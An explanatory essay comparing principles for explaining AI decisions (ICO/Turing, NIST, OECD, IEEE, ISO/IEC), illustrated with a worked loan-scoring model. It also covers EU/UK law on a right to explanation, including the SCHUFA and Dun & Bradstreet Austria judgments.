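# Design principles for explainable AI: transparency, accountability, context and impact

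## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research and practice that aims to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. The need is clearest when an output affects a particular person, called the decision recipient, such as someone who has applied for a loan, a job or a welfare payment. Staff who act on the output also need reasons, as do the auditors and regulators who check the system afterwards.

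Many such systems use machine learning. In supervised learning, the most common form, developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, such as loans that customers did or did not repay. An algorithm then searches for a formula, called the model, that links the facts of each case (the inputs) to its outcome. Given the facts of a new case, the model produces a prediction, a recommendation or a classification.

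An AI system's output leads to a decision in one of two ways. In some organisations, the software puts the output straight into effect, and a decision made this way, with no meaningful human involvement, is called a solely automated decision. In others, a member of staff weighs the output alongside other information and then decides. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) uses "AI decision" for both. This guidance, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, contains the best-known British principles on explaining AI decisions.

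An applicant who is refused a loan by a bank manager knows whom to ask for reasons. If a model scored the application, responsibility may lie with whoever chose the data, built the model, set the pass mark or bought the product, and the applicant sees none of these people. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute say that wherever people would expect an explanation from a human decision-maker, they should expect one from those accountable for the AI system. They let organisations withhold some details, such as the exact signals a bank uses to detect fraud, which would help fraudsters. Organisations must still start from openness and document their reasons for each restriction.

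### Five things that go by the name of explanation

Disclosure means telling people that an organisation uses AI, and where and why. An organisation can disclose its use of AI without explaining a decision. For example, a line on an application form about automated scoring doesn't tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. It can also give an explanation without disclosure, as when a refusal letter lists reasons but omits the fact that a model produced them. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported hearing evidence that people often do not know AI is affecting them, and that the systems are opaque, so nobody can tell why they gave the results they did. A notice addresses only the first problem. The ICO and the Turing use "transparency" to cover both disclosure and meaningful explanation.

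Interpretability is a property of the model itself. A person can follow an interpretable model directly, such as a short points table in which a clerk adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark. Older "expert systems" used rules supplied by specialists. Machine-learning models instead find correlations in data, and as computing power has grown, those correlations have become more complex and harder for people to understand. Explainability is broader. It is the degree to which someone can give reasons for a system's outputs to a particular audience, directly or with added tools. It varies with the audience because a statistician can read an equation that most borrowers would need someone to put into words.

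Organisations explain "black box" models, whose workings nobody can follow directly, with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has been built. A feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes what would need to have been different for the decision to change. With a simple model, an analyst can work out either one directly from the formula. Because the separate method only approximates or probes the model, its explanation can be wrong. A lender might tell an applicant that they were rejected because of a missed payment when the model had actually relied on their postcode. That explanation would lack faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the system did.

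A faithful explanation of a decision may not justify it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what organisations must preserve about their decisions, adopts Tajouri and colleagues' distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. If a recruiter's model ranks a candidate low because of a year's gap in employment, and the gap was maternity leave, a faithful explanation is the best evidence that the ranking was indefensible. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of how people might challenge algorithmic decisions, raises the possibility that decision-makers and those subject to their decisions find different justifications useful. For example, a lender may think repayment statistics are sufficient justification, while an applicant may want to know why the length of time at an address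 should count at all.

The British guidance combines the two ideas. Its chapter *What goes into an explanation?*, from the ICO, gives the primary aim of explaining a decision as justifying the result to the person affected. That seems risky, since people who set out to justify a decision tend to pick the reasons that make it look good. The ICO also wants recipients to know enough of the reasoning to judge whether it is flawed. This works as a corrective, because an explanation is of little use for that purpose unless it could embarrass the organisation.

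The explanation a person needs depends on what they plan to do with it. Someone who accepts a decision may prefer to change their circumstances and apply again, and a counterfactual could be enough for them. It is much less useful to someone contesting the decision, who must argue that it was wrong and that the organisation should change it. *Conceptualising Contestability* cites earlier work that found counterfactual explanations unlikely to contain enough information for a court case. Someone contesting a decision needs to know the rule, the inputs and the authority behind it, and *Record Sufficiency* points out that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the organisation never recorded.

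Accountability, unlike the other four, is a relationship between people. Those accountable for a system must answer to someone who can question them, judge them and impose consequences, and they must be able to show what they did. The ICO includes colleagues, regulators and decision recipients among those to whom an organisation must answer. A company could send every rejected applicant a faithful, readable explanation and still have nobody with the power to reverse a mistake. Responsibility cannot pass to the software, because the people it affects have no way to hold it to account.

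### Process-based and outcome-based explanations

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute distinguish between explanations of a single decision and explanations of the system behind it. The first kind, an outcome-based explanation, gives the reasons for a particular result. A lender might write: "We refused your application mainly because you missed a payment in the past year, and your income and time at your address did not make up for it." If a member of staff made the final decision, the explanation must also cover how that person used the system's output and why they decided as they did.

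A process-based explanation describes how people designed, checked and governed the system. The same lender might write: "Before we began using this model, we tested it on past loans its developers had not used to build it and compared its errors for men and women. Our credit risk team repeats those checks every three months."

A good process does not guarantee a good outcome in an individual case. A clerk may have typed £14,000 instead of £40,000, for example, and testing the system before launch would not reveal that error to the applicant. A sensible-looking reason for one refusal is also weak evidence that the system treats other people properly. The guidance applies this division between process and outcome to six types of explanation, sorted by subject, from the rationale for a decision to its impact.

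### Where the four British principles came from

The principles began in industrial policy. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review on growing the AI industry in the UK. One of their recommendations for increasing the uptake of AI was that the ICO and the Turing develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The UK government took up the review in its *AI Sector Deal* of April 2018, a package of up to £0.95 billion in support from government, industry and universities. It asked the two bodies to write guidance.

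The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute began Project ExplAIn by asking the public. The *Project explAIn Interim report* describes two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, on which 36 people sat for five days in February 2019. The jurors heard from expert witnesses and then chose between imaginary systems, the most accurate of which offered no explanation and the least accurate a full one. Most jurors preferred accuracy in two medical scenarios, stroke diagnosis and kidney matching. For recruitment and criminal justice, they mostly thought explanations important and tended to give up some accuracy to get them. The organisers acknowledged that some experts regard this trade-off as artificial, but kept it so that jurors would have to show how much they valued an explanation. Three roundtables with data scientists, executives, lawyers and data protection officers followed in March. The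 organisers concluded that no single approach to explanation would suit every case, and this became one of the four principles.

The two bodies published a draft in December 2019, with a deadline for comments, according to the ICO (2020), of 24 January 2020. The final guidance followed in May 2020. In the ICO's *The principles to follow*, the chapter that sets them out, the principles come to this:

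- Be transparent: make the use of AI obvious, and explain decisions to the people they affect in a meaningful way.
- Be accountable: assign responsibility for overseeing the system, and answer for it to colleagues, regulators and decision recipients.
- Consider context: fit the model, the explanation and the oversight to the setting, the stakes and the person.
- Reflect on impacts: ask at the start of a project, and keep asking, how the system may affect individuals and the wider society.

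*Explaining decisions made with AI* describes good practice and has never been a statutory code. Its online edition has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, but Rijo (2026) noted in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator still lists it among the guidance it is building on. In *AdTech 3.0*, a November 2026 report on online advertising, the ICO (by then the Information Commission's Office) described a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making as still forthcoming.

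### A loan decision as a worked example

An invented lender uses a model with three inputs to estimate whether an applicant will repay. The model first computes a score, z:

z = −1.5 + 0.05 × income + 0.20 × years − 0.9 × missed

"Income" is the applicant's annual income in thousands of pounds, so £40,000 enters as 40. "Years" is the number of years at the current address, and "missed" is the number of payments missed in the past year. The numbers in front of the inputs are weights. Each extra thousand pounds of income raises the score by 0.05, each extra year at the address raises it by 0.20, and each missed payment lowers it by 0.9. The −1.5 is the score of someone with zero for all three inputs. A real lender would use an algorithm to fit these numbers to its records of past loans.

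The score can be any number, positive or negative, so the model converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. When the score z is zero, p is exactly one half. It approaches 1 as z rises and 0 as z falls. Statisticians call a model of this form a logistic regression.

The lender approves an application when p is 0.80 or more. At that level the odds of repayment are 0.80 to 0.20, or four to one. Since z is the natural logarithm of the odds, the score must be at least the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Managers at the lender chose this pass mark according to how much risk they were willing to take. It does not follow from the formula, and different managers could approve the same applicant on the same score.

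An applicant earns £40,000, has lived at the same address for two years and has missed one payment. The applicant's score is −1.5 + 2.0 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0, which gives a repayment probability of 0.50. The lender refuses the loan.

An applicant turned down by a bank will want to know whether a model was involved in the decision, which facts counted against them and whether those facts are right. If one is wrong, such as a missed payment that was the bank's own error, they need the name of a person or team who can review the case. If the facts are right, they will want to know what would have to change before they apply again.

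The loan officer has to explain the refusal, possibly in person, in words that are true and that the applicant can follow. She also needs to know what a score of 0.50 means. If the model's estimates are sound, about half of a large group of applicants with this score would repay, but she cannot tell from the score whether this applicant would be one of them. The model has no input for the reason behind a missed payment, so if the applicant was in hospital that month, the officer must know whether she has the authority to take that into account.

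An auditor will be more interested in the whole pool of applicants than in this one. He will ask which past loans the developers used to fit the weights, who chose 0.80 and why, and whether counting years at an address in an applicant's favor disadvantages young people and tenants who move often. He will also want to check the reasons given in a sample of refusal letters against the scores.

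## Choosing which set of principles to work to

A lender that wants to give proper answers to applicants, loan officers and auditors can choose among several published sets of principles. These overlap, but they differ in ways that affect what the lender builds, such as whether someone must be available to hear complaints and whether the software must decline to score some applicants.

### The British principles in detail

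The ICO and the Turing give each of their four principles two aspects. "Be transparent" means raising awareness and explaining decisions meaningfully. To raise awareness, an organisation tells people about a particular AI decision before making it. A lender that first mentions its model in the refusal letter has done so too late. The explanation must be truthful, suitably presented and well timed.

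"Be accountable" has two parts, "assign responsibility" and "justify and evidence". For the first, an organisation identifies the people who oversee the system's explainability, puts someone in ultimate charge, and appoints a capable human contact for anyone who wants to query or contest a decision. For the second, it makes reasoned choices about how explainable the model should be, keeps evidence of them, and can show that it gave people explanations. Doing all this doesn't guarantee that the organisation explains its decisions well, but an auditor has little to check without the records.

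The two aspects of "consider context" are choosing appropriate models and explanations, and tailoring governance and explanation to the organisation and the person. The ICO wants organisations to think about the setting, the possible impact and what a person ought to know about the decision while they are still choosing the model. A team that builds the most accurate model it can before looking for a way to explain it has left these questions too late.

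"Reflect on impacts" covers the wellbeing of individuals and of wider society. The individual list includes autonomy, a private life and the ability to make free and informed decisions. The social list ranges from social cohesion and equal treatment to the biosphere and future generations, though a small lender would probably struggle to find anything to write under the last two. The working instruction is more manageable, since it says the team should document each new impact it finds and any steps it takes to reduce it.

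The ICO connects the principles to its six types of explanation. Transparency requires explanations of the rationale and the data, and accountability requires an explanation of who is responsible. Reflecting on impacts requires explanations of fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Context has no type of its own because it governs the choice among the six. The ICO also presents transparency and accountability as extensions of the principles of the same names in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main data protection law.

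### NIST's four properties of an explainable system

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement institute. Its principles, which Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out, apply to systems that need to be explainable. The authors accept that some AI systems do not. The four are:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
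- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The explanation principle requires only that a system give a reason, even an incorrect or unreadable one. Only the next two principles deal with quality. Explanation accuracy, which other writers call faithfulness, does not depend on whether the decision was right. A lender's model might correctly predict that a borrower will default while the lender's letter gives the wrong reasons for the prediction, or it might make a bad prediction while the letter gives the model's actual reasons.

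An explanation's accuracy can conflict with how meaningful it is to its audience. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the level of detail vary with the audience, as a neuroscience professor does when explaining a finding in technical detail to a colleague, more simply to an undergraduate, and differently again to friends and parents. That seems right, provided the simpler versions omit detail without introducing anything false.

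A system that identifies bird species can illustrate knowledge limits. If a user gives it a picture of an apple, it should reply that it found no bird and cannot answer, because apples are outside its domain. If the user gives it a blurred picture of a bird, it should reply that it found a bird but that the image is too poor to identify the species. In this case the picture is within the system's domain, but its confidence in its best answer is below a threshold that the designers set. Each reply is both an answer and an explanation.

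NIST's interest in measurement explains much of what the set leaves out. NIST wanted researchers to be able to measure the quality of explanations, and it states that the principles "do not pertain to the system's usage during deployment". This seems inconsistent with the knowledge limits principle, since a system can only decline to classify an image of an apple while somebody is using it. Most likely, the principles describe properties of the software and leave the organisation's conduct to others, who still have to decide what happens to the person who submitted the image.

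### The OECD and "explicability"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body whose AI principles date from 2019. It revised them in May 2024. Principle 1.3, as OECD (2024) gives it, falls on "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life, including those who deploy or operate it. They should give people information that is meaningful, suits the situation and reflects what current technology allows, for four purposes:

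- to foster a general understanding of AI systems, including what they can and cannot do;
- to make people aware when they are dealing with one, including at work;
- "where feasible and useful", to give plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, so that the people it affects can understand it;
- to enable people whom an output harms to challenge it.

The qualifier "where feasible and useful" applies only to the third purpose. A lender with a complicated model could use it to argue that a plain explanation was not feasible, and the principle does not specify who judges usefulness. But the lender would still have to give a rejected applicant enough information to challenge the refusal, and a challenge seems difficult without knowing some of the factors behind the decision. The qualifier should therefore matter less for refusals than for, say, film recommendations.

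The other OECD principles fill some of the gaps. Under Principle 1.5, AI actors are accountable and should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can analyse the outputs and respond to inquiries. Principle 1.1 covers wellbeing, inequality and the environment. The principles are not binding. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* presents this as a strength because governments can adapt them to national conditions, and reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed them.

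The term "explicability" comes from Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who compared several prominent sets of ethical principles for AI. They found that most of the content matched the four traditional principles of bioethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. They proposed explicability as a fifth, covering both "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?" The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted the term in 2019. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists the group's four principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group also included transparency among its seven more practical requirements and divided it into traceability, explainability and communication.

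Joining the two questions means that transparency alone is not enough. A lender could publish its whole formula while nobody at the company answered for the weight it gives to years at an address, and by Floridi and Cowls's standard it would have done only half the job. But when a single word covers both requirements, an organisation can meet the easier one and claim to have met both. The British set has separate principles for transparency and accountability, which makes the omission easier to spot.

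### What the technical standards add

Standard 7001 from the IEEE, an international association of engineers, grades transparency on a scale from 0 to 5. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and defines transparency as the transfer of honest information that is relevant to the causes of an action or decision and meaningful to the person receiving it. The scale applies separately to five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

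For a robot's users, for example, a designer reaches level 1 by supplying a manual and level 2 by supplying an interactive simulation. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and level 4 one that answers "what would you do if…?" The draft left level 5 undefined for users. For accident investigators, level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings. At level 4 the robot also logs the reasons for its high-level decisions, and at level 5 its designers supply tools for displaying the log. An assessor only has to check whether each feature is demonstrably present. IEEE (2022) published the finished standard in March, and IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that it has five levels for each group.

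A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one of the groups. Winfield and colleagues accept that a claim of compliance alone would therefore mislead, and they want assessors to report the level for every group. Their scope includes loan recommendation systems, but a loan applicant doesn't fit neatly into any of the groups. When a bank employee operates the software, the applicant is not its user but is much more involved than a bystander.

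The standard's practice of recording why a system doesn't need the higher levels would transfer well to lending. In a worked example, an invented company planning a cleaning robot for hospitals has to give such reasons. For accident investigators, its reason is that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. A lender might struggle to explain in writing why applicants did not need a "what if" function.

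The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) mainly adds vocabulary and a catalogue of methods, arranged so that an organisation can match a method to its audience and to a stage in the system's life. Two passages are relevant to choosing between sets of principles, although the specification does not contain a competing set of its own.

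ISO/IEC define an explanation as the expression of either a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, or a "justification", which identifies information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not that information affected the system. This sense of "justification" is narrower than the everyday one, in which a justification makes a decision acceptable. A lender could therefore call something an explanation even if it did not describe what the model had done.

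The other passage concerns end users, and the specification's example is a loan applicant. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for end users can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A refusal letter might focus on missed payments, which the applicant can avoid in future, and leave out their short time at an address, which they cannot quickly change. Such a letter gives reasonable advice for the next application but a poor basis for contesting this one, because an applicant who would have objected to the address rule never learns that it exists. ISO/IEC evidently knew that a helpful account can become slanted, since an annex to the 2025 draft lists "excessive persuasion" as a concern.

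### Where the sets disagree

| Set | On whom does the duty fall? | Must explanations be faithful? | Must the system decline cases beyond its competence? | Do effects on society count? | Who may demand an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO and Turing | The organisation | Yes, they must be truthful | No express duty, though the organisation should check how the system copes with anomalies | Yes, under a principle of their own | Decision recipients; the organisation also answers to colleagues and regulators |
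| NIST, from Phillips and colleagues | The system | Yes, at a level of detail that suits the audience | Yes | No principle covers them | Nobody in particular; the system must suit its "intended" audience |
| OECD | Organisations and individuals with an active role | By implication, since the information concerns what led to the output | No, though people should be able to override or retire a harmful system | Yes, under principle 1.1 | People affected, and especially those harmed |
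| Explicability, in Floridi and Cowls's sense | Both the system and those responsible for it | By implication, in "how does it work?" | No | Yes, through the companion principles | The definition names nobody |
| IEEE 7001, from Winfield and colleagues | The system and its designers | Yes, the information must be honest | Not part of its definition of transparency | Mainly through the public as an audience | Five groups, at separate levels |
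| ISO/IEC | Nobody; it offers guidance on methods | No, comprehension may come first | Outside its stated scope | Mainly through audiences such as policy makers | It lists ten roles, including the "AI subject", but gives none of them a right |

The widest gap is between NIST and the British guidance, which makes governance central. It led to a complaint from David Leslie, who led the Turing's work on ethics and had co-written the British guidance. In *ICO/Turing Institute national UK guidance on AI explainability*, his 20 August 2020 email to NIST about its draft, Leslie (2020) wrote that he could find no mention of the guidance, published that May. He asked whether this was an oversight or a choice about which sources were relevant, and suggested that the British work might have enriched NIST's.

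Leslie had an obvious interest in the matter, but he had a point. In its final version of September 2021, NIST lists the four British principles in its literature review, along with the distinction between process-based and outcome-based explanations, and recognises the importance of both in its summary. But NIST's own four principles contain nothing about assigning responsibility or hearing challenges, which is the main concern of the British guidance.

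The omission is defensible in a document about measurement. A laboratory can test whether an explanation matches a model's workings, but not whether a bank has given the right person authority to reverse a refusal. The omission becomes a problem when an organisation treats a specification for software as a full account of what it owes people.

### The refused loan under two sets

Under the NIST principles, work on the refused loan would begin with the software. The applicant's score of 0 meant a repayment probability of 0.50, below the pass mark of 0.80. The system would have to give reasons along with the refusal, in words the applicant could follow.

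Explanation accuracy would rule out a letter that gives the missed payment as the only reason. That payment lowered the score by 0.9. Without it, the score would have been 0.9 and the probability about 0.71, so the lender would still have refused the loan. An accurate letter also has to mention income and time at the address. It could add that with no missed payments and £10,000 more in income, the score would have been 1.4 and the probability just over 0.80.

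Under the knowledge limits principle, the designers would look for applicants the model wasn't designed to score, such as a person who has just moved to the country, earns £60,000 and has no payment history. Both "years" and "missed" are zero, so the score is −1.5 + 3.0 = 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. The lender approves the loan, but the model has treated someone who had no bills to pay as if they had paid every bill on time. The formula gives a number for any inputs, so the designers must add a separate check that sends applicants with no payment history to a loan officer.

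The original applicant's score of 0.50 is harder to judge. If the task is to predict whether someone will repay, 0.50 is the least confident answer possible, and the system could decline to give one. If the task is to estimate risk, 0.50 may be a sound estimate based on thousands of similar borrowers, and the lender just doesn't want to lend at even odds of repayment. NIST leaves the confidence threshold to the designers, who would do better to check how many past borrowers resembled this applicant than to treat every score near the middle as a sign of ignorance.

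The British principles would require people to act much earlier. Before anyone applied, the lender would state on the form that a model would score the application. It would record its reasons for the formula and the pass mark before an auditor asked for them. It would also check the effects of the address points before launch, and again once it had real decisions to study. The refusal letter would name a person who could review the case.

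If the applicant missed the payment while in hospital, a system could meet all four NIST principles and still leave the applicant with nobody to tell. The ICO and Turing require a capable human contact, so the applicant has someone to tell, and the loan officer should already know whether she may act on the information. The newcomer's case shows a weakness in the British guidance. Under that guidance, organisations should make sure their systems behave dependably when conditions change, but a busy team could easily read this without thinking to stop the model from scoring people on whom it has almost no data.

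A British lender would therefore do best to organise the project around the ICO and Turing principles and use NIST's as acceptance tests for the software. This also works when the lender buys its model from a supplier. The lender can write explanation accuracy and knowledge limits into the contract, but it remains accountable, because the ICO's accountability principle covers organisations that procure or outsource a system as well as those that design one.

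### Whether principles change anything

Choosing carefully among sets of principles is a waste of time if none of them affects what people do. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, cited a 2019 survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena when he wrote that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. He argued that their apparent agreement hid deep political and moral disagreement. Many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics, which have influenced doctors, but he thought AI development lacked four things that had made that influence possible.

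Medicine has a common aim, the health of the patient, and doctors have formal duties to put the patient's interests first, while developers in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Over medicine's long professional history, failures including the experiments in Nazi Germany and the Tuskegee syphilis study led to stricter rules. Medicine also has ethics committees, licensing boards and other proven means of turning principles into daily practice. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can generally carry on working.

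Lending fits the argument about common aims fairly well. A patient and a doctor both want the patient to recover, but a lender and a risky applicant want different things, and the lender writes the explanation. The words "meaningful" and "appropriate" are loose enough to let the lender write whichever explanation causes it the least trouble.

Mittelstadt also objected that words such as "fairness" have several legitimate meanings, which lead to different requirements when someone builds a system. For example, under wider wellbeing, the British guidance from the ICO asks for a system that "treats all individuals equally and protects social equity". One manager at the lender could reasonably cite this line to argue that every applicant should face the same formula, including the points for years at an address. Another could cite it to argue that the lender should drop those points because they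 put renters at a disadvantage. NIST's knowledge limits principle is less open to this objection, since anyone can test the classifier by showing it an apple, but NIST achieved that precision partly by leaving fairness out.

His evidence on behaviour is suggestive but indirect. He cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students, and a meta-analysis of earlier studies on codes of conduct and professional behaviour. The meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes made a difference only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Neither study concerned explanations of AI decisions, but both give good reason to expect that publishing four principles on a website will not, on its own,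 change how a lender behaves.

The same finding answers Mittelstadt, because it identifies conditions under which codes work. Principles can guide conduct once an organisation ties them to tasks, evidence and law. The ICO and Turing guidance, published a year after his paper, partly addresses his complaint about vague statements with few specific recommendations. It links each principle to practical tasks and policies, and recommends keeping proof of what was done. It also addresses organisations, which matches his view that AI ethics should concern businesses and institutions as well as individual developers. The OECD also acknowledges that its principles alone cannot shape trustworthy AI, and offers tools and policy data alongside them.

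Law provides some of the accountability for AI that licensing boards provide in medicine. When Mittelstadt described AI's lack of accountability, he made an exception for risks covered by data protection law, and the first two British principles, transparency and accountability, build on that law. A lender that hides its model or cannot show how it complied may therefore have to answer to a regulator, though the regulator can enforce only the underlying legal duty. The ICO names no GDPR counterpart for the other two principles, considering context and reflecting on impacts, so these depend more on the lender's own managers.

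For "be accountable", the lender's task might be to give a named reviewer the power to reverse refusals. The evidence would be a log of every request for review, with the reviewer's reasons and the result. An auditor who found 400 requests and no reversals would have reason to question the reviews. For "reflect on impacts", the task might be to compare refusal rates for people who had moved recently with those for everyone else. The evidence would be the figures and a signed decision to keep or drop the address points.

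That signature would not settle what fairness means. Mittelstadt thought that people should expect, and even welcome, disagreements about fairness, and that no technical fix would remove them. But the lender would have had to commit to one meaning and give its reasons, so a tenant who thought the decision wrong would have something specific to dispute.

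## Establishing what the law requires

The law already requires some of what the British principles recommend. An organisation can find its legal minimum by asking, for each kind of decision it makes, whether the decision is solely automated, whether it significantly affects the person, which laws apply, and what those laws require the organisation to say and when.

### Four questions about a decision

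The strongest rules on AI in EU and UK data protection law apply only to solely automated decisions. An organisation can't avoid them by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), a law firm's summary of the ICO's latest draft guidance, someone with the power to change the outcome must review every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If the loan officer in the worked example signs the letters but refuses everyone who scores below 0.80, her decisions are probably still solely automated.

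The question is harder when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold scores to lenders but did not grant or refuse credit itself (case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*). On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that a score is itself an automated decision where the lender gives it a determining role (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). If the Court had ruled the other way, neither company would have had to give applicants an explanation, because the agency could have said that it made no decisions and the lender could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

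An effect is significant if it changes someone's legal position, as when an agency stops a benefit payment, or affects them to a similar degree. The introductory text of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A decision about a small sum can qualify, since the leading European case on explanation concerned a phone contract for €10 a month. Leiu reports that the ICO considers context important, because the same decision may be significant for a child or a vulnerable adult and trivial for someone else. An organisation that cannot identify the people for whom a decision is significant should apply the safeguards to everyone.

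Which laws apply to a decision depends on what it concerns and where the people it affects are. A British lender must follow the UK GDPR, the version of the EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. If it also offers loans to people in Ireland, the EU's GDPR and consumer credit law cover those applications too. These laws can impose duties when the organisation collects someone's data, when it makes the decision, and when the person asks about it.

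### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR set the same requirement for solely automated decisions with significant effects. An organisation must tell people that it makes such decisions, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person. Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, and it must then provide the information within a month. Article 15 applies when someone asks to see what the organisation holds on them. The organisation has a month to reply, which it can extend by two more months for complex requests.

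Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who calls this "a version of algorithmic due process", meaning an opportunity to be heard.

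None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The phrase appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties of its own. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that no such right existed. They reasoned that an organisation sends the notices under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so the notices can describe only how the system works in general, and that the identical words in Article 15 should mean the same thing. They also pointed out that the legislators had included "explanation" in the recital but not in Article 22's list of safeguards.

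Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision under Article 22. A person can also make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when there is a particular result to explain. Selbst and Powles also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, since anyone who fully understands how a model works can apply it to their own data. An applicant who can calculate a logarithm could do this with the loan formula.

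On the narrow reading, which *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) calls a "right to be informed", a lender could send every rejected applicant the same paragraph about how it scores applications. On the broader reading, it would have to tell each applicant something about their own case. The Court of Justice did not settle this dispute until 2025.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the €10 phone contract

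An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which heise online's *ECJ* identifies as the former Bisnode Austria. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

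The Austrian Federal Administrative Court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to explain adequately why it could not. CK still received no proper explanation. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, so she went to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

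The Court of Justice adopted the broader reading in its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's national consumer organisations, quotes the Court's phrase "genuine right to explanation" in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), and concludes from the judgment that an explanation must be detailed enough for people to exercise their other rights.

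The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A company cannot meet it by giving a typical reason for refusal, or a plausible account produced by a separate tool and never checked against the model. A "justification" in ISO/IEC's sense would also fail the Court's test, because it need not have influenced the system.

Disclosing the algorithm is not enough either, because the Court did not consider this a concise or intelligible explanation. If the invented lender printed its whole formula in every refusal letter, most applicants would still not understand the decision. SmarterArticles adds that describing every step in the computation would fail for the same reason. A lender must therefore select the relevant information and explain it in terms applicants can understand, though the judgment leaves it considerable freedom in how to do so.

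The Court suggested that it could be appropriate for a company to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The refused applicant in the worked example scored 0 and needed about 1.386. The lender could write that, with everything else the same, the applicant would have qualified with about £28,000 more in annual income or seven more years at the same address. The address figure is useless as advice, but it would help someone contest the decision because it shows how heavily the lender weighs time at an address. A letter giving only the income figure would not meet the requirement to say which data the lender used.

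Dun & Bradstreet had also cited trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data, the Court requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the individual may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Austria had such a provision in section 4(6) of its Data Protection Act, which datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* treats as unlawful after the judgment.

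Trade secrets can therefore still limit an explanation, but the company no longer judges its own claim. This helps people who pursue a complaint. It does less for an applicant who gives up after receiving a letter citing confidentiality, as most people probably do over €10 a month. An organisation that wants to rely on secrecy should decide in advance which details are sensitive. The exact weights might be, but the fact that missed payments count is unlikely to be.

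The judgment binds courts throughout the EU when they face the same question, though the Vienna court had to decide CK's own case. The judgment does not extend the right to decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubted the value of a GDPR right to explanation for this reason, and the judgment does not resolve their objection.

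### Consumer credit and the AI Act

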